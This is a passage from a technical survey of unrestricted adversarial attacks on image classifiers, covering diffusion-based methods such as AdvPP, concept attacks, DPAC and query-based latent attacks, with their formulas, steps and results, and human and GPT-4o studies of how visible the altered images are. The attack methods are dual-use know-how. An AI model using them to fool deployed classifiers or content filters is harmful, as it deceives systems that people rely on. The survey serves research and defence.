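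The victim term, p_vic(x) ∝ exp(−c·f(x)), is large where the classifier's loss f for the attacker's chosen label is small, and c sets the strength of the attack. The distance term, p_dis, is large for images similar to the original.

If p_dis(x) ∝ exp(−D(x)) for some distance D from the original photograph, the most probable adversarial example minimises D(x) + c·f(x), which is the ordinary attack problem with a penalty for distance. When D is the squared L2 distance, p_dis is a normal distribution centred on the photograph and treats all directions of pixel change alike. AdvPP replaces this distribution with a generative model fitted to the photograph. Such a model can assign a higher probability to a large change that keeps the content than to a smaller one that doesn't.

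The trade-off depends on how much the two terms overlap. Suppose an image is a single number, the distance term is a normal distribution centred on 0, and the victim term is a normal distribution centred on 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. Their product is centred on 2, so a typical adversarial example is two standard deviations from both the original and the centre of the victim term. Raising c from 1 to 4 narrows the victim term and moves the centre of the product to 3.2. The attack becomes more reliable, but a typical example is now 3.2 standard deviations from the original.

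To draw real images, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik fine-tune a diffusion model on one photograph and use it as the distance term. At each denoising step they shift the average of the next image by

(c/T) · Σ · g

where T is the number of steps, Σ is the covariance of the noise in that step, and g is the direction that lowers the classifier's loss on the current estimate of the clean image. In effect, this adds a classifier's gradient to the sampler, as AdvDiff does.

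They tested three values of c on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with any wrong label counting as a success:

| c | Success on ResNet-50 (surrogate) | Average success on eight other models |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.5% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 88.4% | 55.9% |
| 20 | 91.3% | 59.6% |

Success rose with c, and people picked out the altered image more often each time.

An experiment on handwritten digits shows the benefit of a better distance term. For each digit, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik trained a model on shifted, rotated and warped copies, then adjusted every attack so that people still read about 90% of its images correctly. Against an adversarially trained network, AdvPP succeeded 100% of the time, because failed draws were discarded, and PGD succeeded 25.3% of the time. Transfer to another network is a fairer test because that network played no part in choosing the draws. In that test, AdvPP succeeded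 61.4% of the time and PGD 15.1%.

### From one photograph to a concept

A wider distance term overlaps more with the victim term. In the one-number example, raising the distance term's standard deviation from 1 to 3 moves the centre of the product to 3.6. The centre is then further from the original, but only 1.2 of the new standard deviations away, and the overlap is about 11 times as large.

*Concept-Based Adversarial Attack* (Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues, 2025) widens the closeness term by fitting it to many pictures of the same thing, such as one corgi in different poses and places. The attacker then produces a new picture of that corgi instead of altering an existing one.

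They support this with a theorem about distance terms of the form exp(−β·D(x)), divided by a constant so that the total probability is 1. A smaller β gives a wider term. The KL divergence from the victim term to the distance term changes with β at the rate

E_vic[D] − E_dis[D]

where each E is the average distance from the centre under that term. Widening therefore brings the two terms closer as long as images from the victim term are further from the centre on average. In the one-number example, the KL divergence falls from 8 nats at a standard deviation of 1 to 1.54 at 3. It reaches its minimum of 1.42 at about 4.1, then rises to 1.89 at 10, so widening helps only up to a point.

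Zhang, McDonagh and colleagues also estimated the effect for 26 real objects. The estimates favoured the wider term for all 26, although for four the spread across target labels was larger than the average difference. These estimates don't directly test the theorem, because they measure the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the distance term to the victim term.

The next experiment attacked ResNet-50, with 30 chosen target labels for each object. AdvPP and the concept attack each drew ten candidates and kept the one for which the target label ranked highest. When candidates tied in the concept attack, a "conservative" version kept the one with the lowest confidence in the target label, and an "aggressive" version kept the one with the highest. HyperIQA scores the quality of a single image, and CLIP similarity compares it with the original. Higher scores are better on both.

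| Attack | ResNet-50, target label ranked first | DenseNet-161, target label in top five | HyperIQA | CLIP similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | – | – | 0.726 | 1 |
| ACA | 6.0% | 2.1% | 0.646 | 0.786 |
| DiffAttack | 84.2% | 7.4% | 0.555 | 0.809 |
| AdvPP (one photograph) | 59.2% | 4.0% | 0.668 | 0.858 |
| Concept attack, conservative | 97.8% | 3.9% | 0.695 | 0.828 |
| Concept attack, aggressive | 97.8% | 11.5% | 0.681 | 0.804 |

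The concept attack succeeded far more often than AdvPP and produced images of better quality, but they were less similar to the original photographs. Some of its high success rate comes from having ten draws. With one draw, it succeeded 81.4% of the time and AdvPP 26.0%, so widening the distance term still made a large difference. DiffAttack's success rate was slightly higher, at 84.2%.

Transfer was weak for every method, even though an attack counted as successful if the target label was anywhere in the model's top five. A random ranking of the 1,000 labels would put the target there 0.5% of the time. The aggressive version transferred to DenseNet-161 three times as often as the conservative one, but with somewhat lower quality and similarity.

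### The cost of steering a sampler

The KL divergence between the two terms is easy to calculate in the one-number example, but for a real diffusion model, nobody can write down the density of the finished images. *DPAC* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead measures how much the attack pushes the sampler while it generates an image.

With very short steps, an ordinary sampler follows

dX = [f − g²·s] dt + g dW

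where X is the current noisy image, f is a known drift, s is the score, g is the noise level and dW is fresh random noise. An attack adds a push u, called the control:

dX = [f − g²·s] dt + g·u dt + g dW

AdvDiff corresponds to choosing u in the direction of the classifier's gradient.

A path is the whole sequence of images from the first noise to the finished picture. The KL divergence from the controlled paths to the ordinary ones is

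KL(paths) = ½ · E ∫₀¹ ‖u‖² dt

This identity is exact and follows from Girsanov's theorem. Over a short step of length dt, the noise has a standard deviation of g√dt, and the control shifts the mean by g·u·dt, which is u√dt standard deviations. Two normal distributions with the same standard deviation whose means are m standard deviations apart have a KL divergence of m²/2. Each step therefore adds u²dt/2 to the total KL divergence, and the integral sums these contributions.

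A constant control of size 0.5 over one unit of time gives ½ × 0.25 × 1 = 0.125 nats, the same value as in the earlier example, where a detector judging one image at a time was right at most 62.5% of the time. Doubling the control to 1 raises this to 0.5 nats.

The KL divergence between the finished images can't be larger than the KL divergence between the paths, because the finished image is only the end of the path. Together with the earlier minimum for any attack, this sets a minimum amount of control for a given success rate. If a classifier already gives the target label to 1% of the generator's ordinary images, an attack that always succeeds needs a KL divergence of at least 4.61 nats, which corresponds to a constant control of about 3.

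Lee and colleagues go on to limit two other distances:

W₂² ≤ 2C · KL(paths)

√FID ≤ L · W₂ + ε

W₂ is the version of Wasserstein distance used in FID. The first limit holds if the generator's ordinary output satisfies Talagrand's inequality with constant C. A standard normal distribution does, with C = 1, so if the KL divergence is 0.125 nats, W₂ is at most 0.5. A distribution made of isolated clusters doesn't satisfy the inequality for any C, because moving a little probability from one cluster to another adds very little KL divergence but covers a long distance. If a generator's image classes are nearly separate, C could be very large.

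In the second limit, L is the maximum rate at which the Inception features can change with the image, and ε allows for features that aren't normally distributed. Small adversarial changes can greatly alter a classifier's features, so L may be very large too. The limits imply that less control permits less damage, but they are too loose to predict an actual FID.

### Pushing across the score

Lee and colleagues argue that one part of the classifier's gradient does most of the harm. They split the gradient w into a part along the score, which moves the image to a higher or lower density, and a part across it, which keeps the density the same. This is like separating a walk on a hillside into climbing and going round at a fixed height. DPAC keeps only the part that goes round:

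u = w − (⟨w, s⟩/⟨s, s⟩) · s

where ⟨w, s⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds the results. If w = (3, 1) and s = (1, 1), the fraction is 4/2 = 2, and u = (3, 1) − (2, 2) = (1, −1).

During the last 20% of the denoising steps, the program does the following:

1. It denoises the image by one ordinary step.
2. It computes the classifier's gradient and removes the part along the score.
3. It rescales what is left to length 1 and moves the image by a chosen amount η in that direction.

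The identity for path KL divergence no longer holds exactly after this rescaling, so Lee and colleagues instead report the sum of the squared sizes of the pushes, which they call energy.

The theory's rule is stricter than the program's. It requires as much probability to flow into every region of image space as flows out, so that the distribution doesn't change. Keeping each point at a constant density isn't enough. If everyone on a round hill walks to the north side without changing height, the crowd is distributed differently. The same happened to the attacked points in the two-spheres example.

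An attack needs this crowding, because if the distribution of finished images stayed exactly the same, the share of them with the target label would too. The ideal projection therefore can't raise the success rate, and DPAC can succeed only because its practical rule lets the distribution change. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some change in density remains, but attribute it to inexact scores and steps of finite length.

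The hill is also a counterexample to another of their results, a bound on W₂ in which only the part of each push along the score matters, apart from an error that vanishes as the steps get shorter. Pushing everyone round to the north involves no movement along the score, yet the crowd ends up there however short the steps are.

### DPAC on ImageNet-100

To test the rule, Lee and colleagues generated 1,300 images from the first 100 ImageNet classes with 200 denoising steps. The target label was always the next class in ImageNet's list. They used ResNet-50 both to guide the attack and to measure its success, so the experiment doesn't show whether the attack transfers to other models. They re-implemented AdvDiff so that it differed from DPAC only in the direction of the push.

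| Strength η | AdvDiff: success | FID | Energy | DPAC: success | FID | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97.1% | 35.35 | 10.0 | 50.1% | 35.74 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 100% | 34.98 | 40.0 | 97.9% | 34.58 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 100% | 34.66 | 160.0 | 100% | 33.90 | 54.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 39.90 | 1,000.0 | 99.9% | 35.09 | 337.6 |
| 10 | 100% | 69.37 | 4,000.0 | 99.6% | 44.89 | 1,350.4 |

At the highest guidance strength, AdvDiff's FID rose to 69.37, while DPAC's rose only to 44.89. But neither attack needed that much guidance, since both already succeeded at least 97.9% of the time at a strength of 1. Both had their best FIDs at a strength of 2, 34.66 for AdvDiff and 33.90 for DPAC, and both succeeded every time. DPAC's advantage at that strength is less than one point, measured on a fairly small sample.

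The energies raise a more serious doubt. AdvDiff's is 40η² at every strength, and DPAC's is 13.504η². The last 20% of 200 steps is 40 steps, and the squared sizes of 40 pushes of size η add up to 40η². If the pushes instead grow evenly from zero to η, the sum is 13.504η². The energies therefore match what would be expected if AdvDiff ran at full strength throughout and DPAC built up to it gradually, whatever direction either one pushed in. This is only an inference from the table, because Lee and colleagues describe the same gradual build-up for both attacks, and their definition of energy includes a factor of ½ that this sum leaves out.

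If it is right, comparing the two attacks at similar energy is fairer than comparing them at the same η. Most of DPAC's protection against collapse disappears when they are compared at similar energy. AdvDiff had an FID of 34.98 at an energy of 40, and DPAC had 33.90 at 54. At higher energies, AdvDiff had 39.90 at 1,000 and DPAC had 44.89 at 1,350.

The theory's limits also concern how far the attack moves images from the generator's ordinary output, whereas the experiment's FIDs compare the attacked images with real photographs. The ordinary output can already differ from real photographs before any attack. Suppose its FID from real photographs is 25, and the attacked images have an FID of 4 from the ordinary output. The square roots of these FIDs, 5 and 2, act as distances, so the attacked images could be anywhere from 3 to 7 away from real photographs, which is an FID of 9 to 49. This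 may be why a little more guidance improved FID at first, which would be odd if FID had been measured from the generator's ordinary output.

An attack here counts as successful whenever ResNet-50 gives the target label. Neighbouring classes in ImageNet's list are often similar animals, such as two kinds of shark, so some images counted as successes may actually show the target class.

### Querying the target at every step

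Transfer attacks and AdvDiff both rely on gradients from a model the attacker holds. Chen, Cheng and colleagues replace them with queries to the target model, which returns its probabilities for each label. Their attack starts from a given photograph:

1. Invert the photograph for 5 of 20 steps to get a partly noisy latent.
2. Try small changes to the latent, decode each result and submit it to the target, with at most *Q* queries.
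3. Use the answers to estimate which direction makes the most likely wrong label more probable, and move the latent that way by at most 0.1 per value.
4. Denoise by one step, then repeat steps 2 and 3 until the image is finished.

This makes six rounds, with up to 360 queries per photograph when *Q* = 60 and up to 720 when *Q* = 120. The researchers tried six ways of choosing the changes in step 2. The strongest, Latent-ZOsignSGD, tries random directions and gives more weight to those that help most.

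Denoising can undo part of the attack, because each step pulls the image back towards its original class. In a two-dimensional toy example, a version of the attack succeeded in only 10% of runs for this reason. The researchers added two optional kinds of guidance. Runner-up guidance, which steers the generator towards the target model's second-ranked label, raised the success rate in the toy example to 100%. Prompt search, which searches for a small change to the numbers that represent the original prompt, raised it to 49%.

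The table shows average results over eleven target models. BRISQUE, like NIQE, scores a single image by its local brightness patterns, and lower scores are better for both. APA-GC is the stronger of two versions of APA.

| Attack | Accuracy of target | FID | LPIPS | NIQE | BRISQUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 89.4% | 57.8 | – | 5.64 | 17.58 |
| DiffAttack | 39.4% | 65.4 | 0.143 | 5.83 | 18.00 |
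| ACA | 38.6% | 64.8 | 0.386 | 7.52 | 26.47 |
| NatADiff | 34.3% | 66.1 | – | 6.74 | 18.06 |
| APA-GC | 17.7% | 72.0 | 0.220 | 5.50 | 24.40 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, 360 queries | 21.3% | 59.4 | 0.108 | 5.19 | 16.95 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD, 720 queries | 12.1% | 59.6 | 0.107 | 5.20 | 16.97 |
| The same with runner-up guidance, 725 queries | 7.9% | 63.0 | 0.132 | 5.20 | 17.22 |
| Latent-ZOsignSGD with prompt search, 665 queries | 15.4% | 60.1 | 0.111 | 5.29 | 16.93 |

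The attack with 720 queries reduced the models' accuracy to 12.1%, which means it succeeded on at least 86% of the photographs they had classified correctly. With 360 queries, the figure is 76%. The attack also reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained models from 83.2% to 9.6%.

Its advantage over the transfer attacks comes partly from using the target model's outputs to adapt each image to that model. DiffAttack and the others work without access to those outputs. The FID comparison may also favour it, because an attack on one chosen model is less likely to disturb FID's Inception features than an attack that fools many models. It also had better LPIPS and PSNR scores. Its PSNR, a measure that uses no neural network, was 23.3, compared with 22.5 for DiffAttack and 21.1 for APA-GC.

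The attacked images scored slightly better than the unaltered photographs on NIQE and BRISQUE. Rebuilding a picture with a generator may smooth away grain that these scores penalise, so the better scores don't make the attacked images more natural than real photographs. Scoring photographs that went through inversion and denoising without an attack would show how much of the difference comes from the rebuilding.

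More queries made the attack more successful and barely worsened image scores. In tests on two of the models, raising the number of queries, *Q*, from 30 to 240 cut accuracy from 53.9% to 7.4%, and FID stayed between 57.7 and 60.8 in every setting tried. Raising the limit on latent changes from 0.02 to 0.1 cut accuracy from 78.9% to 22.4% and raised FID by only 2.2. Better information about the target let the attacker choose more effective changes, much as better gradients did for pixel attacks.

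Stronger runner-up guidance lowered accuracy further, to 6.1%, but raised FID to 67.4. Chen, Cheng and colleagues warn that it can also add features of the competing class to the images. They did not have human raters check whether the images still showed the original class.

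## Studies of human judgement

Researchers have asked people three questions about adversarial images: which label fits an image, which of two images someone has altered, and whether a single image looks real. An attack can succeed by one of these measures and fail by another. For example, a viewer may notice noise all over a photograph of a cat and still label it a cat.

### Do adversarial changes sway people too?

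People must still give an adversarial example its original label, so it matters whether the changes that fool networks also make people more likely to choose the wrong answer. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs by up to 32/255 so that ten networks mistook a cat for a dog, a spider for a snake or broccoli for cabbage, or the reverse. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flickering patterns that cut short further processing, and the viewer chose one of two labels. Control images carried the same pattern upside down, which kept the size and texture of the change but almost never fooled a network.

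Most people made more mistakes on the adversarial images than on the controls: 22 of 35 people for cats and dogs, 16 of 24 for spiders and snakes, and 23 of 32 for vegetables. In some trials neither label was right, as when a session about cats and dogs showed an aeroplane altered towards "dog". In these trials, people chose the attack's target label more often than they would by chance.

These changes were large enough to notice, and people with unlimited time generally still gave the original label. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, gave the rise in errors under brief viewing as 4 to 9 percentage points. They also showed pictures of cats and dogs to 50 people without a time limit. The error rate was 13.5% for adversarial images and 8.9% for controls, so some of the effect may come from the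 pattern covering parts of the animal that people need to see.

They then tried much smaller changes, from 2/255 to 16/255, in three experiments with about 390 people each. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph for as long as they liked and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In one experiment the photograph belonged to neither class, such as an omelette with one version altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". At 2/255, people chose the version altered towards the named class 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figure was 85.3% for a network that wasn't used to make the images. People answered differently about the same pair depending on which class the question named, so they weren't simply choosing the cleaner image.

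Adversarial perturbations do influence people, but only very slightly, and participants made few errors when labelling single images, even with perturbations of 16/255. Bounded attacks therefore don't succeed by changing what people see. Veerabadran and colleagues also found that adversarial images looked more distorted than images carrying a mirrored copy of the same pattern. The pixel changes were the same sizes in both, so a pixel budget doesn't fully measure how visible a change is.

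Researchers disagree about how similarly people and neural networks interpret adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can predict the labels that networks give to a wide range of these images, including some that look like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that agreement fell to near chance with better controls. It attributes much of the earlier agreement to educated guesses, based on superficial features such as colour and on the short list of answers that participants could choose from.

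### Picking out the altered image

Showing people the original beside the altered image tests whether the attack stayed close to its source. Xu, Tao and Zhang (2020), in *D2B*, ran this test on an attack that limits how much a network's internal activations change, instead of how much the input pixels change. Amazon Mechanical Turk users saw each pair for five seconds and chose the image that looked real. If they couldn't tell the two apart, they would choose the adversarial one half the time. The study had 246 participants and 41 attack settings, with 100 pairs per setting and three judgements per pair.

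Against an adversarially trained ResNet-152, an ordinary pixel attack with a budget of about 10/255 succeeded 58% of the time, and people chose its images as the real ones 30% of the time. One setting of D2B succeeded 97% of the time, and people chose its images 41% of the time. A better attack can therefore improve both success and appearance, as Dai and colleagues found with automatic scores. But people still picked the true original over the D2B image 59% of the time, and with 300 independent judgements, chance would rarely produce a result that far from 50%. Xu and colleagues' word "imperceptible" is therefore too strong for this setting.

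*An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a test in which 26 volunteers saw pairs of face images and said whether the first or the second was perturbed, or whether both were the same. Their accuracy didn't differ significantly from chance with changes of up to 4/255. The paper treats this as confirmation that the images were indistinguishable, but a non-significant result can't confirm that. Also, if every pair contained an altered image, volunteers who saw no difference would answer "the same" and score zero, so accuracy at chance level could mean that people often did see the change.

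### Judging one image at a time

Someone who sees an adversarial image outside a laboratory usually has no original to compare it with. Asking people to judge images one at a time is closer to that situation, but they also suspect some genuine photographs of being altered, so the results need to be compared with how often that happens.

*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test with 25 altered and 25 unaltered images. Participants knew that some images were altered, and they flagged 42% of the altered ones at a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255. Interpreting the lower figure requires knowing how many unaltered images they also flagged. The attack was often visible if that share was 5%, but participants were guessing if it was 27%. The paper mentions that accuracy on unaltered images was also lower at 8/255, which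 suggests that people found it harder to tell the two kinds apart.

*Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026) includes unaltered photographs as a baseline. In that study, 72 people rated images from 1 to 5, with 4 or 5 meaning a conspicuous change that harmed the picture. Unaltered photographs received a 4 or 5 in 7.4% of ratings. The least visible of the three attacks received one in 34.5% of ratings, more than four times the baseline rate, while the other two received one in 61.1% and 74.1%.

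### A test for imperceptibility

SCOOTER, the framework by Fazlija and colleagues, builds this baseline into the definition of imperceptibility. An attack is imperceptible if

|average rating of altered images − average rating of real images| ≤ Δ

where Δ is a tolerance chosen in advance. Raters see one image at a time and use a five-point scale from −2 ("definitely modified") through 0 ("unsure") to +2 ("definitely real").

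Fazlija and colleagues recruited people online and screened them in stages. Candidates had to pass a five-plate colour-vision test, because many unrestricted attacks change colours. They then had to find the edited image in at least five of six practice pairs. The researchers had made these edits with an ordinary photo editor, so candidates didn't learn to recognise a particular attack. Those who passed rated 50 real photographs and 50 adversarial images, mixed with six attention checks: three badly corrupted images and three with written instructions. The researchers excluded anyone who failed two checks. In the first study, 74 of the 128 people invited completed every stage.

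Showing that an attack is imperceptible requires showing that two average ratings are nearly equal, which an ordinary significance test can't do. Suppose participants in a small study rate altered images 0.15 points below real ones on average, with a standard error of 0.10. The 90% confidence interval for the gap then runs from −0.01 to 0.31. An ordinary test finds no significant difference, but the true gap could well be 0.3. With too few participants, almost any attack would appear imperceptible by this test.

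Equivalence testing assumes that the gap is larger than the tolerance, rather than zero as in an ordinary test, and checks whether the data rule that out. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one for each end of the allowed range, and both must be significant. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the range. With a tolerance of 0.2, the small study above fails. A larger study with the same gap and a standard error of 0.02 passes because its interval runs from 0.12 to 0.18, even though an ordinary test would report a significant difference.

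Fazlija and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.2 after drawing 50 million random groups of 50 raters from each of their first three studies. In the study where the groups varied most, the group averages for real photographs ranged from 0.75 to 1.11, with an overall mean of 0.92. The tolerance is therefore about as large as the biggest gap between a group's average and the overall mean. It isn't based on an estimate of how large a difference would matter to an attacker or a defender.

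### Six attacks, none imperceptible

In July 2025, Fazlija and colleagues published results from 346 raters on six attacks. Three of the attacks change colours. SemAdv, by Hosseini and Poovendran, shifts hue and saturation but not brightness. cAdv gives a colourisation network misleading colour hints for a few regions, and NCF recolours each region using colours from real scenes. The other three, AdvPP, ACA and DiffAttack, use diffusion models.

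All six attacks targeted a ResNet-50 trained to resist pixel changes of up to 4/255. They started from the same 2,966 ImageNet photographs, and raters saw only images that had fooled the network. The values in the last column were calculated by subtraction.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean rating of altered images | Mean rating of real images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
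| SemAdv | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| ACA | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| NCF | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |

None of the attacks passed the equivalence test. Failing it doesn't by itself prove that a difference exists, but there is little doubt here, because the smallest gap is more than five times the tolerance and the p-values are so close to 1 that a test in the opposite direction would have been highly significant.

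The faults varied by attack. NCF often put strong, unrealistic colours across the whole picture, even though it takes its colours from real scenes, and cAdv left distinct coloured patches. DiffAttack made some textures too smooth and damaged lettering. ACA produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, and the main object often looked abstract. AdvPP made subtler changes, sharpening edges and deforming parts of the background.

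AdvPP and ACA also made people more suspicious of real photographs and slower to rate each image. Real photographs had average ratings of 0.59 and 0.72 in those studies, and at least 0.92 in the others. The same rating therefore means slightly different things in different studies, so the gap between the ratings of real and adversarial images is a fairer basis for comparison. By that measure, ACA did slightly better than SemAdv, although its images had a lower average rating.

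A seventh study covered GA-DMI-FSA, which computes its images on a group of surrogate models and looks for the smallest change that fools other models held back for checking. Only 108 of its 2,966 images (3.6%) transferred to the robust ResNet-50. Their mean rating was −0.52, the same as AdvPP's, while real photographs averaged 0.49. The gap of 1.01 was the smallest of the seven but about five times the tolerance.

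### A robust target, default settings and suspicious raters

Fooling the network was unusually hard because it resisted small pixel changes and the photographs were among those it classified correctly with the highest confidence. In experiments by Zhang, Zhang and Wischik, AdvPP had fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 84.5% of photographs, apparently at the same strength. Fazlija and colleagues suggest that a robust network may also force attacks to make more obvious changes, which would help explain why some images looked worse than the examples in the original papers. The same attacks might produce better-looking images against an ordinary network, but nobody has repeated the ratings with one.

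Each attack ran only with its default settings or those recommended for attacking ResNet-50, so the results don't show how good each attack could look at a lower success rate. NCF succeeded so often that a weaker version with milder colours might have kept much of its success. To find out, researchers would need to collect ratings for each attack at several strengths, much as Dai and colleagues plotted image scores at several pixel budgets.

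The raters were also encouraged to look for faults. The advertisement for the study asked "How good are you at detecting modified images?", the instructions described signs of editing such as odd colours and sharp edges, and a leaderboard rewarded correct answers. About half the images they saw were altered. Someone scrolling through photographs would pay less attention and expect few fakes. Comparing altered images with real ones corrects for a general tendency to answer "modified", but not for the extra care people take when looking for alterations. The test is therefore demanding, and an attack that fails it might still escape notice in everyday use.

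The study asked raters whether images looked real, but not what the images showed. Under SCOOTER's definition, an altered image is an unrestricted adversarial example only if people still give it its original label. Some images that fooled the network may not meet that condition, especially those made by ACA, which redraws the whole picture, so the success rates in the table could be too high.

### Did the more successful attacks look worse?

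Fazlija and colleagues' results suggest that more successful attacks produce images that look less real, although the researchers conclude that success rate doesn't correlate with imperceptibility. Across the six attacks, the Spearman correlation between success rate and mean image rating is about −0.83 (this and the other correlations between attacks below are calculated from their published tables). NCF, the most successful attack, produced the least real-looking images, and the two least successful, AdvPP and SemAdv, produced the most real-looking ones.

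Six attacks are too few to settle the matter. Of the 720 possible orderings of six items, 42 give a correlation at least this strong in either direction, so the p-value is 0.058, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Using the gap instead of the mean rating weakens the correlation to −0.71. Adding GA-DMI-FSA to the calculation with the mean rating strengthens the correlation to −0.89, with a p-value of about 0.01, but that attack had no direct access to the target, so its success rate isn't strictly comparable.

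The attacks also weren't a random sample, and each ran at only one strength. Even so, the data show that more successful attacks did not tend to look better in this study. The results fit the usual trade-off, although ACA and DiffAttack both succeeded more often than cAdv and people found their images more realistic than cAdv's.

### Visibility and transfer within one attack

Fazlija and colleagues also tested whether, among images made by the same attack, the ones that fool more models look less real. They ran each adversarial image through four ordinary classifiers, counted how many it fooled, and correlated that count with the image's average rating.

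| Attack | Correlation between realism and number of models fooled | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| SemAdv | 0.06 | −0.04 to 0.16 |
| cAdv | 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.14 |
| NCF | −0.03 | −0.07 to 0.02 |
| DiffAttack | −0.16 | −0.21 to −0.10 |
| AdvPP | −0.06 | −0.18 to 0.07 |
| ACA | −0.07 | −0.13 to −0.01 |

All six correlations are close to zero. The clearest is for DiffAttack, whose more transferable images looked slightly less real.

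This is compatible with a trade-off between attacks. Suppose one attack makes four images with ratings of −0.2, −0.2, −0.8 and −0.8, which fool 0, 1, 0 and 1 models respectively. A stronger attack makes four images with ratings of −1.4, −1.4, −2 and −2, which fool 3, 4, 3 and 4. The correlation between rating and number of models fooled is zero within each attack, but −0.85 across all eight images.

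Something similar could easily happen with real attacks. All the images from one attack are made with the same settings, so the differences between them depend largely on the photographs. A change may be easy to see because it falls on a plain sky, and it may transfer because other models were already unsure about the object, but a photograph can have one of these features without the other. Raising an attack's strength affects both visibility and transfer. When Zhang, Zhang and Wischik raised AdvPP's strength, it transferred more often and people picked out its images more easily.

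The near-zero figures may also understate the real link. Each NCF image received fewer than two ratings on average, so its score depended heavily on who rated it. Most ratings were near the bottom of the scale, which left little variation to explain. For SemAdv, 92% of images fooled none of the four models.

Across the six attacks, realism is less strongly linked to transfer than to success on the original target. When the attacks are ranked by the average accuracy of the four other models, the correlation between transfer and mean rating is about −0.37. ACA is the main exception to a trade-off. It transferred far better than the other attacks, cutting an ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy from 98.9% to 26.6%, but its images had the third-best rating.

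### Do automatic measures agree with people?

Fazlija and colleagues also scored the attacks automatically and report that the scores rank them in almost the opposite order to the human ratings. The table lists the attacks from most to least realistic according to the raters. The distances use DINOv2 features, and the number of images is each success rate multiplied by 2,966.

| Attack | Images, approximately | Fréchet distance (lower is closer) | Kernel distance (lower is closer) | TOPIQ (higher is better) |
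|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 240 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 |
| SemAdv | 420 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 |
| DiffAttack | 1,340 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 |
| cAdv | 910 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 |
| NCF | 2,730 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 |

Fréchet distance ranks the attacks in exactly the opposite order to people. But small samples inflate this distance, and, except for cAdv, the attacks with more images have lower distances. AdvPP had about a tenth as many images as NCF, so the reversal could reflect poor agreement with people, the effect of sample size, or both. Recomputing the distances with 240 images from each attack would be a simple check.

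Kernel distance, which is less sensitive to sample size, ranks SemAdv and AdvPP first, as people did. Its rank correlation with the human ratings is about 0.43, and TOPIQ's is about 0.37. With six attacks, neither correlation differs reliably from zero. Fazlija and colleagues base their conclusion largely on a combined score, the sum of each attack's ranks on eight measures. Its correlation with the human ratings is about −0.55, well short of the −1 that would indicate a complete reversal.

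Kernel distance is still seriously wrong about NCF's garish images, which score as much closer to real photographs than those by ACA or DiffAttack. People disagreed. One possible reason is that DINOv2's training encourages similar features for an image and a recoloured copy, so the features may be largely insensitive to the changes NCF makes.

Comparisons of individual images avoid the sample-size problem. Fazlija and colleagues compared human ratings with 15 scores that measure an altered image against its original, including PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS. No score did well across all six attacks. TOPIQ had the highest rank correlation with the ratings for four of them. Its correlation was 0.46 for SemAdv, 0.27 for DiffAttack and lower for the other four, including −0.06 for cAdv.

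Disagreement between raters explains part of this. If two people's ratings of the same image had a correlation of 0.2, even a perfect predictor of the general opinion would correlate only about 0.45 with one person's rating, and about 0.85 with the average of ten. This disagreement badly affects the NCF figures but not the AdvPP figures, because each AdvPP image had about ten ratings. Even so, TOPIQ's correlation on AdvPP was only 0.10. For the attack that people found hardest to spot, the automatic scores barely helped predict which images would look real.

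### AI models as raters

A model that takes images and instructions as input might replace some human raters. Fazlija and colleagues gave GPT-4o nearly the same guidelines they gave their participants and had it rate each image separately. A full set of GPT-4o's ratings for one attack would cost at most about $5, compared with about $293 for a human study.

GPT-4o rated 95.8% of real photographs positively. It rated 88% to 95% of the images from SemAdv, cAdv, NCF and DiffAttack negatively, but only 61.4% of ACA's and 29.5% of AdvPP's. Its ranking of the six attacks was similar to people's, with a rank correlation of about 0.77, but it gave AdvPP's images an average of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. GPT-4o was therefore useful as a first check for obvious attacks but unreliable for the subtlest one, where researchers would most want accurate ratings.

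That result is from 2025, and stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o. More recent studies of ordinary images found a similar weakness. *ImagenWorld* (2026) compared a model's ratings of generated and edited pictures with people's ratings. The correlations ranged from 0.57 to 0.70, mostly about as high as the agreement between people. But the model's ratings of visual artefacts matched people's less closely and were too lenient about flaws such as unreadable text and glitches at the edges of objects. The faults that DiffAttack and AdvPP produce include damaged text and deformed backgrounds.

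*Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (Mehmood, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on pairs of images that differed in contrast, colourfulness or overall appeal. No model matched people on all three. Some gave very consistent answers that disagreed with human judgements, so repeating a question is not a good check on a model's accuracy. Agreement with people was generally better when the differences were larger, as with GPT-4o and the more obvious attacks.

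### Using a generator's errors to predict naturalness

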